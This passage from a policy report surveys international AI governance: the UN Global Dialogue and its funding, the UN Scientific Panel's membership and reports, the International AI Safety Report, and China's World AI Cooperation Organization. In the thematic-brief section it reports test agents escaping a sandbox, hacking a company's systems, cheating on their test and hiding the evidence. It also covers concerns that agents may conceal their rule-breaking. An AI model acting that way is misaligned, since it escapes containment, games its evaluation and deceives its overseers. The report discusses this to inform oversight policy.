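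### Capacity building without a fund

The co-chairs' summary records calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told delegates that AI diffusion was 27% in the Global North and 15% in the Global South, and that the gap was growing.

The Dialogue has no money to close that gap. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General is to support it "within existing resources", and capacity building relies on existing programmes. Guterres had proposed a $3 billion fund in New Delhi. The nearest equivalent in Geneva was a UN plan to support "networks and funding mechanisms", and UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* gives no amount or date for it.

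UN agencies launched an expanded catalogue of their own work, the UN AI Resource Hub. Officials said it contained more than 1,000 AI initiatives, according to the UN's transcript of the final plenary, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. They counted 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, but only 87 initiatives involved more than one body. The catalogue was strong on AI tools and research but had much less on training. It can help officials in countries such as Zambia find courses, but it does not fund computing time for their ministries.

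A speaker from the Inter-American Development Bank suggested blended finance, in which public money absorbs part of the risk so that private investors will contribute. This could work well for broadband or data centres, which earn revenue. It is less suitable for testing whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in a language with few speakers, because the test earns investors nothing. Such testing would need grants, and that need is the best argument for a fund.

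### How equal were the seats?

In its press release, the UN promised every government "an equal seat" and said that developing countries would take part "with full standing to shape outcomes". Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing* restated this as equal standing for the first time.

The claim is fair as a description of the formal rules. Any UN member could attend and speak, and one co-chair had to come from a developing country. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* also gives the attendance as 163 countries, about 84% of the UN's membership, while EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* puts it at more than 170. Brookings' statement that all 193 members sat at the same table therefore describes who was invited more accurately than who attended.

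Travel costs and visas made it harder for some people to get to Geneva than for others. The resolution provides no travel budget. It encourages governments, companies and foundations to pay for participants from developing countries and requires them to make these contributions public. Publication is an important safeguard because a technology company could pay for the trip of an official whose government may later regulate it. According to Richardson, African representatives complained that high visa refusal rates kept their experts out of global discussions, and some suggested an "AI passport".

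The number of delegations also does not show how many had technical staff. Over 60 ministers attended the Dialogue, so most delegations came without a minister. The safety and human rights sessions on 7 July ran at the same time, so a single diplomat could not follow both. Bogantes Zamora said that fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy. Delegates from the rest may have had no agreed national position to present, which would make their three minutes of speaking time less useful.

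The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She spoke about adoption and economic growth and wanted governments to treat industry as a full partner, since companies often understand AI development better than governments do. The United States took part only at working level, so "peripheral" is a fair description. Aneja and Gupta use the word when they place the country "outside of or peripheral to" the Dialogue, but they first describe it as absent, which is incorrect.

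The United States lost little by having such a modest presence, because the Dialogue cannot order a company to publish test results, delay a model or pay for safeguards. It can influence its AI companies at home, whoever represents it in Geneva. Governments such as that of the Philippines have no right under the Seoul commitments to advise companies on their risk thresholds. They can use the Dialogue to ask for that right, though the companies do not have to answer.

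### What the Dialogue could become

Aneja and Gupta, of Digital Futures Lab, welcome the wider range of participants but think that the Dialogue avoided questions of power. They object to its assumption that more AI is good for development and that countries without it simply have a deficit to overcome. They also found that speakers rarely named the companies or governments responsible for the harms they discussed, and that war and domestic surveillance were largely missing. The resolution excludes war but not police surveillance, so the omission of surveillance is harder to excuse.

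They propose three changes. Evidence from civil society and affected communities should have a formal route into the Dialogue's priorities and recommendations. Regional meetings should be regular and have the mandate and resources to influence the agenda. Where researchers have thoroughly documented a harm, the Dialogue should move from discussion to obligations, including mandatory disclosure by companies and enforceable red lines.

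The Dialogue could not carry out the last and most ambitious proposal under its present mandate, since binding obligations would require national laws or a treaty. But Aneja and Gupta also suggest that the Dialogue give regulators practical tools, such as procurement standards and systems for reporting incidents. That would fit the existing mandate and Costa Rica's proposals, and a country could use the tools without waiting for American agreement. Regular regional meetings would be harder to arrange with existing resources.

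The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026, the president of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea to co-chair it. No Caribbean government attended the Bletchley summit, while South Korea belonged to the inner group there and co-hosted the next summit.

Williams and Cha will have a harder task than their predecessors because they must seek governments' agreement on the "common understandings". Participants in a July discussion at Brookings were unsure how the process would advance, partly because of changes in the UN's leadership. They also noted that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. The common understandings will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may decide whether the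 Dialogue and the scientific panel continue.

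## The expert bodies that assess AI risk for governments

Few diplomats can judge for themselves whether an AI model could help build a weapon or deceive its testers, so they depend on summaries of the research. Two international bodies now write these for governments. The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report in 2023. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, in the resolution that also created the Global Dialogue. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel.

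### Who produces the Safety Report

The second edition of the Safety Report appeared on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Some work at universities such as Oxford and Berkeley, and others at specialist groups such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. The British AI Security Institute runs the report's secretariat.

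For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of an Expert Advisory Panel. Australia chose Liming Zhu of Data61, and its civil society and industry contributors included the Gradient Institute, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The field is so small that the people who produce the evidence often help to summarise it. Both Data61 and the Gradient Institute, for example, had helped Australia with the safety institutes' test of AI agents.

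The 29 nations were the Bletchley signatories without the United States, plus Mexico and New Zealand. They include three African states and have about 58% of the world's people, by the same 2023 figures as before. The United States had nominated an adviser for the first edition, but Bengio confirmed to TIME that it declined to back the second. Backing the report meant naming an adviser, which does not commit a government to the findings.

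### What the 2026 edition covers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations. Four of its eight chapters on risk are about misuse: crime using AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Two are about malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of control), and two are about systemic risks (effects on labour markets and on human autonomy).

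Misuse takes up half of the chapters in the risk section, and loss of control takes up an eighth. The global AI divide has no chapter of its own, although the background material notes that people in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America use AI far less than people elsewhere.

The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, had 13 chapters on risk. Six covered systemic risks, including the global divide in AI research, market concentration, privacy and the environment, and another covered bias. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition to emerging risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN's new panel. The British government had defended the Bletchley agenda in a similar way, arguing that other risks could be left to other forums. This time, they are left to a panel that belongs to all UN member states.

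### How the UN chose its panel

The UN invited applications to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries. According to the panel's *FAQ*, reviewers first assessed each candidate's expertise in AI and related fields. The UN then chose 40 people, aiming for a mix of disciplines, regions, genders and levels of development, and considered nominations from governments. No nationality could have more than two members. The UN chose 19 women and 21 men.

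The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates for the panel, Guterres said in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. He then submitted a single list to the General Assembly, which could accept or reject it. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest.

The next table groups the members by nationality and by the workplaces listed in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*. "Region" means the UN regional group.

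| UN regional group | Members | Nationalities | Work in own region | Work in another region | Both, or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 15 | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Germany (2), Israel, Italy, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States (2) | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | China (2), India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | 6 | 1 | 3 |
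| African | 8 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 4 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Eastern European | 3 | Latvia, Poland, Russia | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The Western European and Others group has 15% of UN member states and about 12% of the world's people, but 38% of the seats. Africa has 28% of the states and 20% of the seats. The membership is still much wider than that of the safety institutes' network, where Kenya is the only African member.

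Members' workplaces are more geographically concentrated than their nationalities. All seven members who work outside their own region work in Western Europe or North America. They include four of the eight African members, who hold posts at universities in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States. Some keep close ties with home. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, for example, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

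Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an opinion article by a former employee of the International Atomic Energy Agency, argues that such a panel includes mobile individuals but not the institutions of the countries they come from. The article is right that most members have employers in the Global North, but it gives no source for its claim that more than two thirds come from the Global North or hold a second nationality there. At least 18 members are nationals of developing countries, so the claim would be true only if five or more of them also held a nationality in the Global North. The UN's biographies do not mention second nationalities.

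Technology companies are also well represented. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral works for Google DeepMind and Maximilian Nickel works for Meta. All three companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. These members know things about frontier systems that few academics do, but they also help to assess risks from products their employers sell, which is a conflict of interest even when disclosed.

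### The vote on 12 February 2026

The Assembly usually makes such appointments without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

The United States and Paraguay voted against the UN's Panel. The American representative objected to the UN's role rather than to any member's qualifications. She invoked sovereignty, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The vote came within days of the Safety Report's publication, which also lacked American backing.

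Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, over his links to Russian state institutions. He is a managing director at Sberbank, a large state-owned bank. Tunisia also abstained. Neither Tunisia nor Paraguay appears to have explained its vote in the meeting.

The other 72 UN members did not vote. The article in Envoy notes that small island states and smaller African countries were especially likely to be absent, and interprets this as quiet dissatisfaction. That may be true of some, but small missions often cannot staff every meeting, and a state can lose its vote by falling behind on its UN dues. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records that at the same meeting the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had paid enough to bring their debts below the level at which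 a state can lose its vote.

Governments that supported the Panel wanted different things from it. China asked it to treat capacity building as a "core issue", and Iran asked it to listen to developing countries. The EU's speaker stressed scientific excellence and independence. The British representative urged members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

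### A report in three months

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. It released its first report on 1 July, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The resolution had provided no new money, and the Panel's secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for financial or other support.

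The July document is preliminary. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a press release by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). As with the Safety Report, the authors had the final say over the content, and no member has to endorse every point.

Three of the eight main findings in the preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) are about how unequally AI is distributed. A few companies build the leading models, and the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters. Developers and testers cover only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Countries also differ in their ability to influence how companies develop AI, and the Panel considers this ability as important as access to AI.

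The other findings cover weak testing methods, the conditions that make AI useful, AI agents, disinformation and human rights, especially those of children. The Panel reports that an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also cites a case involving Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "gonorrhoea" as "diabetes".

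### The first thematic brief

The Panel may also publish briefs on particular subjects. In July it named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible topics. The first brief, published on 21 September 2026, was about losing control of AI agents.

An incident that summer prompted the change. A group of agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. According to the brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the agents reached the internet in pursuit of a goal nobody had given them, which was to cheat on the test and hide the evidence.

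The Panel distinguishes a model that pursues the wrong goal from one that makes an ordinary error. A model that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge will usually improve as it becomes more capable, but greater capability can make a wrong goal worse because the model gets better at reaching it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it, all of which were present in this incident: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

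The immediate lesson the Panel draws is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and it does not predict a severe loss of control from this one case. It is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Because a local failure could spread across borders, the Panel suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. If so, even governments of countries with no frontier developer have a direct interest in how developers test their agents.

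### The Barbados summit

The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, planned for November 2026, was separate from the Panel's meetings. Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, called the summit in response to such incidents. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported beforehand that the organisers expected about 150 participants, including members of the Panel. They planned no negotiated text, but hoped for pledges and wanted to discuss a voluntary framework to help countries manage AI risks. One roundtable was to cover access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

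Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, explained the reason for this wider agenda to Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. He said that risks from frontier models matter, but that risks also arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards, accountability or an understanding of local conditions. He also said that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six.

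### Two lists of risks

The next table compares the Safety Report's 2026 edition with the Panel's preliminary report. A risk without its own chapter may still come up elsewhere in the Safety Report.

| Risk | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crime and deepfakes | Own chapter | Covered, with emphasis on women and children |
| Influence and manipulation | Own chapter | One of eight main findings |
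| Cyberattack | Own chapter | Covered, with a long case study |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Own chapter | Mostly an evidence gap; extent "poorly understood" |
| Unreliable systems | Own chapter | Covered, including medical mistranslation |
| Loss of control | Own chapter | Part of the finding on agents, then the first brief |
| Labour markets | Own chapter | Covered; overall effect unclear |
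| Human autonomy | Own chapter | Covered, including dependence on chatbots |
| Global AI divide | No chapter | Three of eight main findings |
| Discrimination | No chapter | Covered under human rights |
| Privacy and surveillance | No chapter | Covered under human rights |
| Environment | No chapter | Covered, and also an evidence gap |
| Military AI | No chapter | Outside the mandate |

The Panel's report covers all eight subjects in the Safety Report and adds deployment harms and inequality, so development concerns did not replace frontier risks. It covers each subject in less depth, because about 45 pages before the references have to cover everything from crop forecasts to escaping agents.

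The two lists alone do not show that a more diverse membership produces a broader agenda. Guterres told the Panel at its first meeting that its mandate was "intentionally broad" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The Safety Report also had a chapter on the global divide in 2025, under the same chair and with almost the same governments nominating advisers. Its list became shorter because its writers narrowed the scope. In this comparison, the remit explains more of the difference than the members' nationalities do.

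### What counts as evidence of risk

A stronger criticism of both bodies is that they summarise existing research and are not tasked with collecting new data. They will therefore tend to miss harms that nobody has studied, whoever sits on the panel.

Some risks are much easier to document than others. A laboratory can test whether a model can exploit a software flaw by running it on a thousand examples, and publish the success rate within weeks. Documenting the credit-scoring harms that Orembo describes could take a year of fieldwork. Both would be good evidence, but there is more of the first kind, so a fair summary of the literature will contain more of it.

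Company publications add to this imbalance, because a person harmed by an AI system in Dhaka has no comparable way to publish evidence. The Panel's case study on cyberattack relies partly on posts by Anthropic, which developed the model, and Mozilla, which used it to find flaws in its browser. The Panel could hardly leave out such important findings, but it warns that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

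Courts and parliaments also create public records of harm that a scientific panel can cite. One of the Panel's most detailed accounts of individual harm concerns a 14-year-old boy who died after a chatbot drew him into a fantasy relationship. His mother told the story in testimony to the US Congress. In a country where no committee holds such a hearing and no family can afford to sue, a similar death might leave no public record.

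The Panel acknowledges that the evidence on AI's effects is concentrated in rich, English-language settings, and that economic studies are biased towards large firms and formal work. Its examples include a fall in the relative employment of young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, and almost no effect in Denmark. The contrast is useful, but both countries are among the world's richest. The Panel discusses the companies that dominate chip production, but mentions data annotation only among the subjects that need more research.

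Such gaps can survive in a summary. The body of the Panel's report states that about 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary omits the country and changes the year to 1945, so a finding about the United States becomes one about jobs in general. The Panel also repeats the UN advisers' figure of 118 countries outside AI governance, credits it to the UN's trade and development body, and omits the limits of the original count. These are small errors in a report written in three months, but a minister who reads only the summary cannot notice them.

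### Should a scientific panel follow expertise or population?

The usual reply to complaints about representation is that a scientific assessment should be correct, and that the people best able to make it correct should write it. Whether an agent broke out of its test environment, for example, does not depend on the nationality of the person who reads the logs. The EU and the United Kingdom leaned towards this view when they tied the Panel's legitimacy to scientific excellence and rigour.

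Allocating seats strictly by population would also produce odd results. China and India would have about 14 of the 40 seats instead of three, while the Western European and Others group would have five. Such a panel might lack specialists on the systems that governments most need to understand. The UN's method of assessing merit first and then balancing the membership is a sensible compromise, and its pool of 2,600 applicants was large enough to make merit and balance compatible.

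The reply is weaker on deployment harms, because expertise about them is often local. A leading machine learning specialist who does not speak Tigrinya cannot tell that a Tigrinya translation names the wrong disease. Someone who knows how people in East Africa use mobile money can more easily recognise a new kind of fraud there. Selecting for expertise can therefore include these people, provided the selectors look beyond the best-known universities and companies.

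Expertise also does not settle which questions to study first. Scientists can estimate how likely an agent is to escape and how often a medical chatbot misleads patients, but choosing which to investigate this year requires judging whose harm is more urgent. The Panel made such a choice when it devoted its first brief to loss of control. That choice is easy to defend after a real break-in, but it also shows how an incident at one American company can become a top global priority. If the Panel published its procedures, as the British representative requested, other governments could see how it makes these choices and argue for different ones.

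A broader membership can help the Panel notice what is missing from the literature. Vukosi Marivate, a member from South Africa, also co-chairs the Global South AI Safety Report. If that work appears before the Panel's comprehensive report, the Panel could cite it. But studies like these need money for fieldwork, and the UN resolution that sets out the Panel's task of summarising the world's evidence provides no funding to collect it.

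## The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the UN Dialogue ended in Geneva, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China proposed the organisation and hosts it. Twenty of the other 28 founders had signed none of the texts from the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits.

### From a Chinese initiative to a treaty

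The plan grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative called for all countries, whatever their size or political system, to have an equal right to develop and use AI. It also supported talks within the UN on a new international institution for AI.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Eleven months later, China was still inviting all parties to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* notes that no government had formally announced its membership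 before the signing.

The organisation is not part of the UN. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026), which summarises a report by the business publication Caixin, describes it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Both descriptions can be true, since members can promise to support the UN without giving the General Assembly any say over what they do.

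China calls the World AI Cooperation Organization the world's first intergovernmental organisation on AI. The claim is fair if it refers only to bodies that states create by treaty. Governments had worked together in the Global Partnership on AI since 2020, but they did not create it by treaty.

### What members take on

The agreement covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, organs, decision-making procedures and membership, according to *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster's CCTV News. Members remain free to cooperate with anyone else, and membership will not put "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. So although the agreement is a treaty, which is rare in this field, it seems to require little of members in how they build or use AI.

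CCTV News lists three areas of work. The priority is capacity building, through training, joint research and exchanges on technology and policy. The organisation will also match countries that need AI systems with countries that can supply them, and encourage open-source projects. Finally, it will support the UN's role and help carry out the Global Digital Compact.

Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, a Russian business news report, says that Russia's Foreign Ministry has published the agreement. It names China as depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and receives notices of ratification. The voting and funding terms matter most for the balance of power, but neither this report nor CCTV's explains whether members decide by majority or consensus, or how they will share the costs.

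Some of these rules did not yet exist when members first met, in Beijing, later in the year. They discussed drafts on the council, the secretariat and financial procedures, according to Iranian state television (IRIB News, *پیشنهاد ایران برای ایجاد دپارتمان اخلاق هوش مصنوعی*). Emadoddin Fatemizadeh, an Iranian official who took part, hoped the council would hold its first formal session the following month.

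China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, as Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) records. The organization had 38 founding members by then, and China was the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted it by decree later that month, as Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported on 18 November.

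The agreement's effective date is less certain. Клерк.ру gives 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two.

### Who joined

Supercar Blondie, a car and technology website, gives the full list of founders in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. The list matches Reuters' count of ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table covers these 37 countries but not the 38th, and uses the same 2023 population figures as the Bletchley count.

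| UN regional group | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July | People (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 522 |
| Asia and the Pacific | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 2,322 |
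| Eastern European | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 165 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 264 |
| Western European and Others | None | None | 0 |

The original 29 founders make up 15% of UN members and have 37% of the world's people. The 28 states that signed at Bletchley had 61%, mainly because they included India and the United States. With the eight later signatories, the organisation's shares rise to 19% of states and 41% of people. Without China, the population share falls to 23%. The organisation's figures assume that "Congo" means the Republic of the Congo, as it does in UN usage. If it means the much more populous Democratic Republic, each of the organisation's population shares rises by about one percentage point.

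Thirteen African states signed, one more than endorsed the New Delhi declaration and ten more than signed at Bletchley. South Africa, which did not endorse the New Delhi declaration, was among the founders. Nigeria and India are not among the 37 founders.

Several founders also take part in Western-led initiatives. Brazil, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Senegal, Serbia and South Africa signed the Paris statement. Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are members of the Global Partnership on AI.

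The countries that signed the text later still count as founding members and could influence how the organisation works. Iran, which signed on 31 July, took part in all four sessions on the draft rules in Beijing and proposed several changes.

### The risks Xi named

Xi opened the World AI Conference the day after the signing. Much of his speech was about unequal access to AI. He wanted governments to help Global South countries build capacity and warned against creating a new "historical injustice" in AI, according to a report in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, *習近平世界人工智能大會發表主旨講話 「AI非某國獨奏應全球合作交響」*.

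He also asked countries to oppose the overuse of national security arguments in AI and the placing of one country's security above that of others. *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, an article in the Italian newspaper La Verità, connects his criticism to American export controls on advanced chips. The American government sees those controls as a way to reduce a danger, while Xi sees them as a danger because a country that cannot buy the chips may fall behind.

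Xi treated some safety concerns as legitimate rather than as excuses for restriction. He called for monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses, and said that AI must always remain under human control.

### Safety and development in the chair's statement

The conference ended with a 15-point statement from the chair, which the Chinese news site Jiemian published as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*. Governments did not sign it, and it is separate from the founding agreement, so it is evidence of China's agenda rather than of what the founders accepted.

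Four of the points concern security, covering general safeguards and human control, frontier models, AI agents, and misuse by terrorists and organised crime. The point on frontier models describes potential threats to critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and calls on leading companies to proceed "with prudence" and equip their models with guardrails. The point on agents says that they should have clear limits on what they may decide, and that people should be able to trace the agents' actions.

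The Shanghai statement says more about frontier risks than the 90 countries in New Delhi agreed to say. But it does not call for outside testing of models before release, or name anyone to check whether companies have been prudent. It mentions personal information and workers' rights, but not biological and chemical weapons, discrimination or human rights.

Development takes up more of the statement. The chair wanted wider use of AI in farming, health and education; open-source cooperation; international trade rules for AI; and a larger role for developing countries in supply chains. The description of the new organisation is entirely about development and cooperation. The organisation aims to bridge the AI divide and help the Global South strengthen its capacity in "innovation, application and governance". The description does not use the word "safe", which the Foreign Ministry includes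 in its summary of the agreement's aims.

KBC, the public broadcaster of founding member Kenya, reported the statement with a similar emphasis in *Global leaders back new framework for AI governance at Shanghai Summit*. The article called the AI divide "a key focus" and did not discuss security until near the end.

Neither half of the statement comes with a budget. The difference is that Xi backed the development half with offers of his own.

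### What China offers

Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. He also promised to set up AI application centres with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and BRICS, and to provide Mazu, a Chinese weather warning system, for use in 30 countries.

The training offer is useful but small, at 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each of some 130 developing countries. That could give a ministry in Vientiane or Lusaka a few officials who can write a sensible contract for an AI system, but it would not staff a testing institute. The content of the courses also matters, because an official gains less from learning to operate one company's model than from learning to find its faults.

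### An answer to the Global South?

Xi described the organisation as a response to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and thought the organisation could become a leading institution in global AI.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. But he also said, without exempting China, that neither a handful of countries nor a handful of companies could govern AI.

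The membership gives Xi's claim some support. Most founding members had not taken part in the early summits, and the organisation puts capacity building first, as governments did in their submissions to the UN Dialogue. Mongolia's former president Nambaryn Enkhbayar told the Shanghai conference that governance was "not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). He wanted countries to have a chance to join the AI economy first.

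Exclusion from Western groups cannot fully explain why countries joined the World AI Cooperation Organization. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya joined even though they had been invited to Bletchley. They may want training and technology from whoever offers them. Russia also joined, though it is not a developing country and already takes part in plenty of other forums.

Iran's reasons were more political. According to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, its delegates in Beijing asked for affordable access to computing power and models, and blamed sanctions for widening the gap between countries. They also raised military AI, which the UN Dialogue excludes, and alleged that its use by the United States and Israel had led to the deaths of 168 pupils at a school in Minab. True or not, the allegation concerns a kind of harm that no earlier summit in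 this series had put on its agenda.

### Or a new dominant convenor?

La Verità ran a headline saying that China wants to dictate the rules of AI. The Business Times' opinion article *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues, more subtly, that the organisation does not need formal authority to shape how the world uses AI. Chen likewise describes China's package of training and infrastructure as part of a bid to influence global governance.

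Influence of this kind could build up through ordinary decisions. An official might train on a Chinese model, her ministry might buy the system she knows, and local developers might write software that works with it. Ten years later, changing supplier would be expensive, even though nobody had voted to adopt Chinese standards. American companies gain customers in much the same way, but they don't usually have an intergovernmental organisation to introduce them.

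China also proposed the organisation, provides its headquarters, acts as depositary and hosted its first meeting. Some of this is weak evidence of control. The UN is based in New York, for example, but other members outvoted the United States over the Scientific Panel. The World AI Cooperation Organization is also open to all countries, unlike the Bletchley summit.

The other founders' dependence on China is more worrying. No other member comes close to China in building frontier models, and no G7 or EU country has joined to offer an alternative. Meanwhile, China has agreed to a separate dialogue with the United States on the most dangerous systems, in which the other founders have no seat.

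The financial rules will be the best early evidence of how independent the organization is from China. If China pays for most of the budget through contributions it can withdraw, other members will hesitate to oppose it, even if they have equal votes. Regular dues from every member would make the secretariat more independent but leave it with less money. The choice of who leads the secretariat will also matter, as will the council's ability to adopt a project that China has not proposed.

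Iran's request for a department of AI ethics, which Fatemizadeh said several members welcomed, is an easy first test of this because China has little reason to object. A harder test would be if Zambia's health ministry asked the organisation to check a Chinese chatbot in Bemba, one of the country's main languages, and the testers found that it gave dangerous advice. Zambia would gain something the safety institutes' network has not given it if the testers could publish the result and recommend another supplier, but if the report stayed in Shanghai, the country would have a new supplier and hardly more say over its own risks.

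## What African governments put first

Thirteen African states joined China's new organisation in 2026, and twelve endorsed the New Delhi declaration. In April 2025, 52 signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali, so African governments are willing to sign declarations about AI. Fewer may have backed the other initiatives because the texts left out what African governments care about most.

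### Thirteen strategies and 35 speeches

Iluobe and Selvan tried to establish what African governments put first on AI. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements about AI that ten governments and the African Union (AU) issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of the AU and 13 countries, although their introduction gives the number as twelve.

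They read each document in full and graded it, having decided that the texts were too few and too varied to sort by software. They graded each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and how specific its plans were. They sorted the speakers into "Development Champions", who mainly promote growth, "Governance Advocates", who stress ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers", who do some of both.

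All 14 strategies received the top grade for development, but their safety grades varied much more. Because the study graded the strategies and did not count mentions of each topic, it cannot show how often governments mention jobs, bias or data protection.

| Safety grade | Strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
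| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
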